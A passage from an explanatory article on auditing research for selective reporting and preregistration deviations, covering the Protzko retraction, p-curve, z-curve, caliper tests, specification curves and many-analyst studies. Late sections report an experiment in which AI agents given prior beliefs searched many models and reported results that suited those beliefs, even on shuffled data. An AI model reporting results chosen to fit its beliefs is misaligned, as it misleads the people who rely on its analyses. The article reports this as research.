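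Only one of the 89 audits, COMPare, tried to correct the discrepancies it found. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and sent the journal a letter about each of the 58 trials with a discrepant outcome. Only three of the five journals were willing to publish the letters.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued in 2016 that critics should compare a paper with the trial's full protocol instead of its registry entry. Protocols are more thorough, and researchers are more likely to update them when plans change before the study starts. But a protocol is often made public only with the paper, so outsiders cannot know what it contained before then. It makes sense to compare the paper with both documents, and to treat a change that appears only in the protocol as undisclosed unless the paper points it out or a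 third party can date it.

### Do the changes favour the researchers?

If researchers changed their plans to get better results, the changes should favour significant findings. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of deviations might suggest. The TARG group estimated that between 49% and 66% of outcome discrepancies favoured statistically significant results, a range that just includes an even split. Trials with a discrepancy were no more likely to report significant results than trials without one, and industry-funded trials had fewer discrepancies than others. Van den Akker and colleagues expected added and changed hypotheses to be significant more often than the rest, but did not find sufficient evidence of this.

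These findings do not clear any individual paper. A discrepancy count includes both teams that switched outcomes on purpose and teams that forgot what they had registered, so an average can hide a deliberate minority. An auditor who finds an undisclosed deviation has found a gap in the reporting, but still has to ask whether the change affected the result. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues did not test whether deviations changed results, and Claesen and colleagues counted all deviations equally.

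The quickest check is to run the registered analysis. If the data are public and the plan is exact, this may take an afternoon, and it gives the number the researchers would have reported if they had followed the plan.

### When researchers should deviate

Following the plan is sometimes a mistake. Suppose a team registers a test that assumes reaction times follow a bell curve, but the recorded times have a long tail of slow responses. The registered test may then have the wrong error rate, and a method suited to such data would be better. Lakens, in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), accepts such deviations. Other reasons he gives for deviating include unforeseen events, errors in the plan, and situations the plan didn't cover. He evaluates each deviation by its effect on the severity of the test, in Mayo's sense, and on the validity of the conclusion. A change can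 make a test somewhat less severe and still be worth making if the planned analysis would have answered the wrong question.

A reason for deviating from the plan is easier to trust if it doesn't depend on the results. In one disclosed deviation from the badge study, a team planned to stop at 80 children and recruited an 81st by mistake, which gives little reason for suspicion. In another, the researchers excluded four people who had clearly ignored the instructions. The rule for excluding them was not in the plan, but the researchers reported that including them changed none of the results. Readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives, because the paper also gives the registered version of the result.

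The third team had registered a single analysis of two measures together but ran a separate analysis of each. It explained that the measures were not highly correlated, which made the approaches equivalent, and that separate analyses tested the competing hypotheses more directly. The team could not have known the correlation beforehand, and the correlation doesn't favour either hypothesis. The second reason is more questionable, because the team could have seen before collecting any data which analysis was more direct, and readers cannot tell why it noticed only afterwards. An auditor would accept the disclosure but still want to see the planned analysis.

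If researchers are still blinded when they check the data for errors and broken assumptions and amend the plan, the amendment deviates from the original registration, but the result can't have prompted it.

Reviewers of medical evidence can grade this formally with RoB 2, the tool that Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, recommends for judging the risk of bias in a randomised trial. Its last part, on selection of the reported result, has three questions. Did the researchers analyse the data according to a plan they had finalised before they could see unblinded outcomes? Are they likely to have chosen the reported number, because of the results, from several eligible measurements, such as different scales or time points? Are they likely to have chosen it that way from several eligible analyses? A yes or "probably yes" to either of the last two makes the risk high. The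 risk is low only if the researchers followed a prespecified plan and both answers about selection are no or "probably no". Every other trial gets "some concerns", including one with no available plan and no sign of selection.

This question is better than whether the paper deviated, because it separates analyses changed for innocent reasons from those chosen for their results. But it requires a judgement about motive and opportunity, on which two competent reviewers may disagree. RoB 2 also grades one reported result at a time, so it can't grade an outcome that a team measured but left out of the paper entirely. Cochrane treats that omission as a separate problem of missing evidence. Comparing the plan with the paper catches both selectively reported results and omitted outcomes.

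### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", by John Protzko and colleagues. Four laboratories had spent six years making new discoveries and repeating one another's experiments. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, announced that the effects in the replications of 16 findings were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. Earlier replication projects had found about 50%. The paper reported a replication success rate of 86% and credited "rigour-enhancing practices", including large samples and preregistration. It also stated that its own analyses were preregistered.

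Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked for that preregistration. Their critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), states that replicability was not the outcome the project set out to study, and that the analyses of replicability were not preregistered as the paper claimed. The project was designed to test whether the act of studying an effect makes it shrink, an idea known as the decline effect. The effects did not decline, and the published paper presented the project as a study of whether good practices produce replicable findings. Its authors had moved most of the discussion of the decline effect into the supplement during peer review.

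The critics could reconstruct this because the team had kept its files on OSF, where outsiders can see when each file was posted. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reports that the notebooks with the paper's main results appeared about a year after other analyses that the paper omits. Bak-Coleman reported that he and Devezer had emailed the authors, who replied but after a week could not say whether the analyses matched a preregistration, which they thought might be somewhere in the documentation. On 11 December 2023, the editors warned readers that the paper was under criticism (UNSW Business School, 2024).

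The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica Hullman, one of the investigation's reviewers, quotes the retraction notice in a blog post (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). The notice lists four concerns: the authors misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test; they did not preregister the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had; they selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data; and they reported data and analyses incompletely. In the terms of the comparison table, the main question was changed and undisclosed, and the main analysis was added. The false statement of preregistration made this worse than an ordinary undisclosed deviation, because readers who believed it would see no need to check.

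All the authors agreed to the retraction because the paper had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disputed the journal's other concerns. They said they planned to submit a new version and to look further into the pilot studies, the small early experiments that produced the 16 findings. One of the two critics, commenting under Hullman's post, rejected the description of the affair as an "embarrassing mistake". The critic said the authors had obscured the project's original purpose and withheld or played down results that did not fit the conclusion.

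The pilots affect whether the conclusion was sound. Hullman found that the paper compared replications sometimes with the pilots and sometimes with the later confirmatory tests, so it was unclear which discoveries had replicated well. The paper said the pilots were preregistered too, but she could find only a few registrations. Two referees had pointed out before publication that details about the pilots were missing.

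The 86% also depended on how success was measured. Spiegeloog, a magazine at the University of Amsterdam, reports that 71% of replications succeeded by another measure in the paper's supplement, which checked whether a replication's estimate fell inside the confidence interval of the confirmatory test. As Bak-Coleman and Devezer argued in an earlier draft, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), the design could not show that the practices caused the high rate. The project had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without them.

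The title may still be true. Some effects in social science are robust, and a large, careful study will usually find them again, so some researchers can surely achieve high replicability. The retraction does not show that the 16 findings are wrong, but the paper no longer counts as a planned test of its own thesis.

Gelman, replying to Hullman, thought the retraction might be fair. But he pointed out that unjustified causal claims and missing preregistrations are common, so journals would have to retract enormous numbers of papers if they applied the same standard everywhere. He thinks retraction is too slow and too rare to fix the literature. Hullman agreed with that, but did not think it unjust to single out this paper, partly because its authors had known about some of the problems for years.

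### What the comparison costs

Referees could make this comparison before a paper appears, but in one survey only about a third of peer reviewers of clinical trials said they examined the registration. Sending referees information about the registration does not seem to be enough. C. W. Jones and colleagues tested this in a 2022 trial and found no effect on discrepancies.

The TARG group tried giving the job to a dedicated reviewer. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a non-randomized feasibility study on 21 manuscripts submitted to two journals. The group had invited 18 journals, but only five agreed to take part and only these two sent manuscripts. The first version of the check had 18 items and took a median of 105 minutes for a manuscript with a clinical trial registration and 210 minutes for one registered on OSF. The reviewers then switched to eight guiding questions and stopped looking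 for minor discrepancies, which cut the median times to 28 and 50 minutes.

Authors mostly cooperated with the discrepancy reviewers, who made 59 comments on the twelve manuscripts that were published. The authors dealt fully with 31 comments and partly with 10. Most of the ignored comments were on three manuscripts. The few authors and editors who answered a questionnaire liked the process, though people who disliked it may not have answered. It is still unknown whether discrepancy review reduces undisclosed discrepancies. The group estimated that a randomised trial would need about 49 manuscripts in each arm to detect a fall from 33% to 10%.

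An hour or less per paper is little time compared with what a study takes. Consistency between reviewers is harder to achieve. Two reviewers of the same manuscript usually wrote similar reports about the large discrepancies, but their ratings of how important it was to address them agreed hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They easily settled most differences through discussion, often because one had seen something the other had missed. An audit should therefore have two readers who work separately and then discuss their findings.

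A language model could serve as one of the readers. The psychologist Jamie Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a tool that uses a language model to find the passages in a registration and a paper that deal with the same decision, and leaves the verdict to the user. This division of work makes sense because finding the passages is tedious and easy to check afterwards, while scoring the model's verdicts would need a set of correct answers. Human reviewers have not been able to supply such a set for the importance of a discrepancy.

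## What traces does selection leave when there is no plan to compare?

For most papers there is no plan, and an auditor may have only the published numbers. Selection can still show in these numbers, because results that researchers picked for being significant tend to be distributed differently from unselected results. Detecting the difference usually takes many results, so the available tests work better on whole literatures than on single papers.

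### P-curve

In *P-Curve* (2014), Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed plotting only the significant p-values from a set of studies, because so many non-significant ones go unpublished. If none of the effects exists, the significant p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.05, with a fifth below 0.01 and a fifth above 0.04.

Real effects produce more very small p-values than p-values just under 0.05. The ratio grows with the studies' power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of the true size. At 46% power there are about six p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05, and at 79% power there are about 18. P-hacking can produce the opposite pattern, because researchers who stop at the first significant result often stop with a p-value just under 0.05. When Simonsohn and colleagues simulated a researcher who tested for a non-existent effect after every five participants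 per condition, the p-values clustered near 0.05.

The simplest test counts how many significant p-values lie above 0.025. If the effects don't exist and nobody p-hacked, each significant p-value is equally likely to fall above or below 0.025. Suppose an auditor collects ten independent significant results and finds nine above 0.025. Of the 1,024 equally likely arrangements, ten have exactly nine above and one has all ten, so the chance of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 1%. Real effects would make that chance even smaller, so p-hacking is the likelier explanation. If five out of five fell below 0.025 instead, the probability of that result with no real effects would be 1/32, or about 3%.

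P-hackers who don't stop at the first success can escape this test. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking in *Big little lies* (2023) and found that if researchers run all their analyses and report the smallest p-value, the curve leans towards zero, as it would for a real effect. The lean can be slight, but a hundred significant results would usually be enough to pass the test for a real effect even if each was the best of twenty independent tests of non-existent effects. About 62% of such results have p-values below 0.025.

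*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) also found this strategy much harder to detect than stopping at the threshold. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) offers tests that can catch some of it by checking whether the curve is steeper than any set of studies without p-hacking could produce. No test can catch all of it. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that simple forms of selection can produce exactly the same distribution as a literature with no selection and much larger effects.

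### The dispute over p-curve

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, reviewed 186 papers that cited the current version of p-curve. They found that 84% of the p-curves in those papers were significant for "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting could not be the only explanation for the results. They recommend against using the tests at all.

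One of their complaints is that a single result near the threshold can decide the outcome. The current version converts each p-value to a score and adds the scores, and a p-value just under 0.05 gets a score extreme enough to cancel the rest. Three studies with z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 pass the test at p = 0.048 (a z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, and 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05). Rounding the last z-score to 1.96 raises the test's p-value to 0.198, and the set fails. A stronger result from one study can also weaken the overall verdict, because a study with p = 0.054 is left out of the curve, but at 0.049 it would enter and count against the rest.

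Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely agrees that p-curve has these properties but argues that the examples are unrealistic. When he made every p-value in a simulated set slightly smaller, the verdict moved the wrong way in only 0.2% to 2.8% of cases. He also calculates that a study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. Rounding makes the problem more common than this figure suggests, since the same study would report a z-score of 1.96, to two decimals, about once in 270 times. An auditor should therefore always look at the check he points to in the p-curve app, which shows how the result changes when the most extreme values are dropped.

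Morey and Davis-Stober also disagree with Simonsohn about what the test should respond to. Given one p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045, the original version of p-curve finds evidential value (p = 0.012), while the current version does not (p = 0.68). Morey and Davis-Stober think one overwhelming result should be enough to refute the hypothesis under test, which is that none of the studies has a real effect. Simonsohn wants the test to favor several moderately strong results, because a single extreme one may come from a reporting error or fraud. His preference makes sense for an audit, but Morey and Davis-Stober are right that passing the test establishes only that at least one study has a real effect, and users often treat a pass as if it validated the whole literature.

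The most important practical criticism of p-curve concerns its estimate of average power. Replication Index's *The p-curve z-curve exchange* (2026) explains that p-curve fits a single power figure to all the studies, although effects and sample sizes usually vary. In Morey and Davis-Stober's example of mixed effects, the true average is 66%, but the estimate settles at 87%, and adding more studies does not correct it. Simonsohn replies that variation alone causes little error, since estimates in his own simulations with widely varying power were off by about one percentage point. He attributes the problem to studies with extremely high power, above about 99%.

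Real literatures do contain such studies. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) points out that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for the Reproducibility Project, a large attempt to repeat published psychology experiments. The actual rate was 36%. That gap is too large to ignore, although replications can fail for other reasons and Replication Index is the blog of Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop a rival method.

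P-curve also leaves the auditor with choices, such as which studies to include. One team applied p-curve to 34 studies of "power posing", the idea that expansive postures make people bolder, and found the evidence lacking. Defenders of the idea added more studies, for a total of 55, and found "clear" evidential value. Simonsohn and colleagues had recommended fixing the rule for including studies in advance and publishing a table that shows where each p-value came from. Auditors should do both, because they could otherwise be selective in their own choice of evidence.

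### Too many successes

A run of significant results can be suspicious even if no single p-value is. Five independent studies with 50% power should produce two or three significant results. The chance that all five are significant is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so a paper that reports five out of five has probably left out a failed study or some failed analyses. The calculation assumes the effect is real, so it does not suggest that the effect is false. If there were no effect, a single planned test would be significant only 5% of the time.

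A study's power is hard to know. If five studies each have 80% power, there is a 33% chance that all five will find a significant result, so that outcome needs no special explanation. The test of excess significance, which John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos published in 2007, estimates each study's power from the average effect across all the studies. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, objects that selection inflates this average, which makes the studies seem more powerful than they were and the excess of significant results seem smaller. The test also assumes that every study has the same true effect.

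Z-curve, which Schimmack helped develop, allows effects to differ between studies. It uses only z-scores above 1.96 and models them as a mixture of studies with expected z-scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6. It finds the mixture that best fits these significant results and uses it to estimate how many non-significant results the same studies should have produced. This gives an expected discovery rate, the share of all tests that should have been significant, to compare with the published share. For instance, if 100 studies average 50% power and half of the non-significant results go unpublished, 50 of the 75 published results are significant, which is 67% instead of the expected 50%.

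Inferring missing results from the ones that remain takes a lot of data. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *Concerns about the z-curve method*, simulated sets of 100 studies in which a quarter of the effects did not exist and the others were easy to detect. In 40 of 100 runs, z-curve missed all the non-existent effects. Its 95% confidence intervals for the expected discovery rate contained the true value only 65% of the time. František Bartoš, one of z-curve's developers, replied that coverage comes close to 95% with 1,000 studies, and that he had not expected people to use the method on small meta-analyses. Schimmack called the simulated mix of effects unrealistic and said that 50 significant results are enough, though the software had accepted as few as ten.

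Even a large dataset may not settle whether publication bias is present. Van Zwet and his co-authors analysed more than 20,000 medical studies from Cochrane's database and thought some publication bias probably remained. By van Zwet's account, Schimmack ran z-curve on the same data and found no evidence of any. In Schimmack's later simulations, tests for publication bias often missed it even with 1,000 studies when the true effects varied. He now recommends estimating the amount of bias and looking at the upper end of the confidence interval, which shows how much bias the data cannot rule out.

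### Counting on both sides of the line

In the caliper test, which Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra introduced in 2008, the auditor counts the results just above the significance threshold and those just below it. The threshold, z = 1.96, is a convention, so in a narrow enough window the two counts should be about equal. The test doesn't require an estimate of power.

*On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) applies the test to political science studies that compare cases on either side of a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won and narrowly lost. Among studies that used an automated rule for how close to the cutoff a case had to be, one z-score was up to 20% below 1.96 and ten were up to 20% above. If z-scores were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of a split at least this lopsided towards significance would be 12/2,048,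 or 0.6%. Among the other studies, where researchers had more freedom to choose, three results fell on each side within a slightly narrower window. One would expect p-hacking to produce a larger excess above 1.96 where researchers had more freedom, but the paper calls these samples worryingly small.

Even odds may also be the wrong comparison. If every study had 80% power and reported honestly, about 58% of the results in that 20% window would be above the threshold, and the probability of the political science split would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. Narrowing the window reduces this problem but leaves fewer results to count. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a window of 0.1 on each side of the threshold contained only three estimates.

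Larger collections of results make narrow windows practical. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Abel Brodeur and colleagues applied the caliper test and other methods to more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. The signs of selection varied greatly with the research method. They were strongest in studies using instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes without an experiment, and weakest in randomised trials. This pattern fits p-hacking better than a general preference among editors for positive results, because economists can often choose among many instruments, while a trial's design settles more in advance.

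A surplus of results above the significance threshold does not by itself show who did the selecting. Elliott and colleagues note that the distribution of results can't in general be used to distinguish p-hacking from publication bias without further assumptions. If researchers report honestly but journals reject their non-significant papers, the published results will still show a surplus. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) looked for further evidence in industry-sponsored phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval. The number of results jumped at the threshold of 1.96, but the excess was not concentrated just above it, as one would expect if investigators had nudged non-significant results over the threshold.

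### One paper with one result

None of these methods can do much with a paper that has one key result. A single success can't be an excess, and a caliper count of one always falls entirely on one side of the threshold. Suppose the result's p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. That range contains 20% of significant results for non-existent effects and about 7% of those from honest studies of real effects at 50% power, so the p-value is only weak evidence against the claim. It is not evidence of p-hacking, because a planned test of a non-existent effect is as likely to land there as in any other range of the same width below 0.05.

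An auditor can still recalculate the p-value from the reported test statistic. If the test statistic is correct, a discrepancy between the two p-values shows directly that the particular paper misreported its result. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a check of 2,470 p-values reported as exactly 0.05, which found that 67% were larger and had been rounded down.

### Signs in the text

The wording of a paper can also suggest that a hypothesis or analysis was post hoc. The introduction may predict an effect only in left-handed women under thirty without explaining the restriction. The authors may exclude participants without giving a reason, or score a questionnaire differently than in their earlier work. *Big little lies* mentions teams that used different inclusion rules to test closely related hypotheses.

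Simonsohn and colleagues tested one such sign. They suspected that when researchers randomly assign people to conditions but report the result only after controlling for another variable, the simpler analysis has often failed. They collected 20 such experiments from a leading psychology journal and found that the p-values were skewed towards 0.05 (p = 0.031 for the skew). In 20 experiments from the same journal without suspicious wording, the p-values were skewed towards zero. The sign therefore seems informative about a group of papers, but the test could not identify which of the 20 experiments had been p-hacked, and some probably had not been.

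How much a sign should count against one paper depends on how often it also appears in papers without undisclosed selection. Suppose that 30% of the papers in a field involve undisclosed selection, and that an unexplained exclusion appears in 40% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, 120 with selection and 140 without it would have an unexplained exclusion. An auditor who alleged selection in all 260 would be wrong more often than right, even though the exclusion raises the probability of selection from 30% to 46%.

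Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A narrow hypothesis may come from an earlier study that the team forgot to cite, an exclusion may be so routine in a laboratory that nobody explains it, and a measure may have been changed because the old one worked badly. The auditor should ask for records that would show why each choice was made. For the hypothesis, this might be a grant application or ethics form from before the data were collected. For the exclusion, it is the date of the rule and the complete data file, which also lets the auditor rerun the analysis with everyone included. For the measure, it is the questionnaire as participants saw it, with the scoring instructions. If the team no longer has these records, the auditor can report that the choice is unexplained, but not that the researchers made it because of the results.

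## Does the conclusion hold under other reasonable analyses?

An auditor who has a paper's data can examine a single result much more closely than its p-value allows. The auditor can first run the authors' code to confirm that it gives the published number, then run other analyses that the authors could equally well have chosen. A multiverse analysis covers every combination of the defensible choices. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates in order of size and usually comes with a statistical test of the whole set.

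### Building a specification curve

Suppose a school randomly assigns pupils to a tutoring programme, and a paper reports that the programme raised their marks. The auditor first lists the choices the researchers faced and the defensible options for each. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, admit only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Here the researchers could have used the June test or the September test. They could have dropped pupils who missed the test or estimated their marks from earlier ones. They also had five sensible sets of control variables, from none at all to age, earlier marks and class together. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 specifications. (For a circuit, the list would include the method of removing a component.)

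The auditor runs all 20 analyses and plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If the ten June estimates are all larger than the ten September ones, the grid shows that the result depends on the date of the test. The plot also shows where the published estimate ranks among the 20.

The 20 estimates come from the same pupils, so they aren't independent, and counting the significant ones doesn't test the whole curve. Instead, the auditor shuffles the labels that show which pupils had tutoring, runs all 20 specifications on the shuffled data, and records the median estimate. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times. If 30 of the shuffled medians are at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value for the curve is about 0.03. Shuffling removes any effect of the tutoring but keeps the overlap between specifications, because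 all 20 use the same shuffled data.

This works well for randomised experiments. In observational data, people who got a treatment usually differ from those who didn't, and a simple shuffle would erase those differences along with the effect. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) warns that a suitable shuffling procedure is sometimes hard or even impossible to find. One alternative is to subtract the estimated effect from each person's outcome and draw many new samples from the adjusted data. A guide on R-universe, a site for statistical software, plots the real curve against the range of curves from samples in which the effect is zero.

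*Specification curve analysis* (2020), the published version of Simonsohn and colleagues' paper, applies the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other on hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. Even a robust result can be wrong if every specification shares an error, like the faulty scale in the diet example.

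### What the published estimate's position reveals

Suppose the tutoring has no effect, and the 20 specifications are equally good, in the sense that each gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2 marks. If the researchers report the largest estimate, it will usually be well above zero. For k independent estimates with a normal distribution, the expected excess of the largest, in standard errors, is

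E(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x. This gives about 1.16 for k = 5, 1.54 for k = 10 and 1.87 for k = 20. The best of 20 would therefore show a gain of about 3.7 marks from useless tutoring. Most of the excess comes from the first few alternatives, and doubling them from 10 to 20 adds only a third of a standard error.

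Real specifications are correlated because they use mostly the same pupils and marks. If the tutored group happened to contain more able pupils, nearly all the estimates will be too high. Let ρ be the correlation between any two estimates. Each estimate's error then has a part that all 20 share and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of √(1−ρ) standard errors. Choosing the largest estimate favours high values of the separate part but has no effect on the shared part, so the expected excess falls to √(1−ρ) × E(k). At ρ = 0.9, the largest of 20 estimates exceeds the truth by 0.59 standard errors on average, or 1.2 marks. The chance of a significant result in the favourable direction is 2.5% for one planned analysis, about 40% for the best of 20 independent analyses, and about 8% for the best of 20 at ρ = 0.9.

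The auditor should therefore look at both the rank of the published estimate and its distance from the median. If the researchers reported their best result, it ranks first of 20 even when all the estimates are close together. The distance shows how much the choice of specification could have mattered. If the top estimate is only half a mark above the median, selection made little difference to the result.

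A researcher who chose one of the 20 specifications at random would have a 5% chance of reporting the largest estimate, while one who searched for the largest would always report it. The top rank is therefore evidence of a search, but not proof. The researchers may have followed a convention in their field, such as using the June test and controlling for earlier marks. The best specification can also give the largest estimate, for instance because it uses the most accurate measure. A middle rank doesn't rule out selection either, because the researchers may have stopped at the first significant result or chosen the hypothesis itself after seeing the data.

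*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) gives an example with no sign of selection. Of its 200 specifications, 198 gave a negative estimate, with a median of −0.533. The declared main estimate was −0.474, at the 62nd percentile, so most of the alternatives gave a stronger result. The paper does not count how many of the 200 were significant, because the specifications overlap heavily.

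Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, turn the position of an estimate into a number, the m-value. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared set of sound ones, and t the published result. Then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

The largest of 20 equally likely estimates has an m-value of 2 × 1/20, or 0.10, so a small multiverse cannot show that a result is very unusual. Miao and colleagues built a large one with AI agents, which fitted more than 6,000 specifications to survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Other agents reviewed the methods and passed 4,392 specifications, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. Human teams had already reported 897 results from the same survey. If these were typical draws from the agents' set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40%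 among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also arise because some teams used unusual methods, which can give an extreme result without anyone having looked for one. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that did not appear in the agents' set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different AI system, the two sets agreed on 93% of the classifications below 0.05. The m-value therefore depended little on which of the two systems they used, but both systems may differ from human analysts in the same way.

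They also showed why reading a report closely is no substitute for running the alternative analyses. They gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four questions and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they searched, and they then reported ones that suited their beliefs. On the immigration question, this happened even after the researchers had randomly reassigned the immigration figures so that they were unrelated to attitudes. An AI reviewer nevertheless found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports.

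### When many analysts get the same data

A multiverse contains only the alternatives its compiler thought of. In a many-analyst study, several analysts instead get the same data and question, and each decides how to answer it. Gao and Xiao (2026) recount the best-known examples in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. Twenty-nine teams with the same soccer dataset disagreed about the size and significance of an effect, and 73 teams testing one social-policy hypothesis disagreed even about the direction of the effect. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses, the variation between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. The finance project took about 27 person-years.

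The organisers of many-analyst projects may have picked questions that leave analysts unusual freedom. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) therefore used a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently re-analysed one claim from each study, and 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses in total. Each analyst first tested the claim in the way they thought best and decided whether the data supported it, then calculated a single statistic to compare with the published one.

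In 74% of the re-analyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The estimates agreed less often. Only 34% were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, although 57% were within 0.20. The 0.05 limit is strict, because the standard error of d is about 0.2 in an experiment with two groups of 50 people. An estimate can therefore miss the limit and still differ from the original by much less than its margin of error.

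All the analysts upheld the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies (the match with the share of close estimates is a coincidence), and more than half did in 80. The number of unanimous studies tends to fall as more analysts take part. If each analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the paper, five would all agree about 22% of the time and ten only about 5%. The actual figure is higher than 22% because some claims were easier to confirm than others.

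The disagreement doesn't seem to come from poor analysts, since those who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to confirm a paper's claim. The type of study mattered more. Analysts unanimously upheld the claim in nearly half of the experimental studies, but in less than a third of the observational ones, which usually involve more analytical choices.

The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured large effects, or the new analysts may have favoured small ones. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to remove or reduce this shift, but to have little effect on the spread between analysts. Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis in advance, but doesn't make that analysis better than the alternatives.

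The true spread may be larger, because the analysts could read the original paper and may have followed its approach. Gao and Xiao saw strong imitation among 150 AI agents testing six hypotheses about financial markets. The agents disagreed widely, and written reviews of their work barely changed this, but most of the disagreement vanished after the agents read the five top-rated reports. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI estimates clustered around one human team's result from the soccer study. This only weakly supports that result, because the AI analysts had started from the team's specification.

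In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) had volunteers check 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The volunteers reproduced more than 85% of the published claims with the original materials. When they changed parts of the analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

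How often the published result held depended on what the re-analysis changed. It held in 78% of re-analyses that measured the explanatory variable differently, 64% of those that changed the sample, and 45% of those that measured the outcome differently, though only 96 re-analyses were in this last group. The median re-analysis found an effect 99% as large as the published one. The published results had a surplus just above the significance threshold, which a caliper test is designed to detect, but the re-analyses did not.

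*Nature* published both studies in the same issue in April 2026. Their main figures, 74% and 72%, are similar but measure different things.

| | Aczel and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Random sample from many social and behavioural fields, 2009–2018 | Non-random sample from 12 economics and political science journals, 2022–2023 |
| Failed reproductions | Removed beforehand | Counted in the results |
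| Re-analysis | Each analyst built an analysis of one claim | Teams altered the published analysis, often for several claims |
| Success | The analyst concluded that the data supported the claim | The estimate stayed below p = 0.05 in the same direction |

An analyst can judge that the data support a claim even when one test narrowly misses significance, but the second study would count that miss as a failure. However, a team that changes only the control variables keeps the rest of the published analysis, which makes agreement more likely. The second study's journals also have unusually strict rules on sharing data. The two figures therefore don't establish whether economics is more or less robust than psychology, and neither measures how often a finding would appear again in new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues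 in the same issue, tested 274 claims this way and replicated 55% of them.

### Who chooses the alternatives?

Critics can make almost any effect look weak by adding poor specifications to the multiverse. Suppose all 20 specifications for the tutoring programme show a clear gain. A critic then adds three more choices, each with one sound option and one poor one. The multiverse grows to 160 specifications, of which 140 contain at least one poor option. If the poor options hide the effect, the median will be close to zero, although the original evidence has not changed.

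Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers often treat analysis options as interchangeable without looking closely at whether they are. They describe three ways options can differ. One option may measure the outcome less well than another, like a five-question quiz in place of a full exam. It may estimate a different effect. For example, if tutoring works by getting pupils to study longer, controlling for hours of study removes part of the benefit the paper set out to measure. Or it may be less precise, perhaps because it discards half the pupils.

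A multiverse analysis can include all the options if there are good reasons to think they are equivalent, but if there are good reasons to prefer one, it should leave out the others. Often nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating the multiverse as openly exploratory then.

This is a strong objection to careless multiverses but not to the method itself, because an auditor can decide which options are sound before seeing any estimates. Gao and Xiao built this order into their procedure. One AI agent lists the possible choices in a paper, a second rejects invalid options and decides how to test for significance, a third then runs the analyses, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The direction of the effect usually held, but its significance often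 did not, and in two papers no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction.

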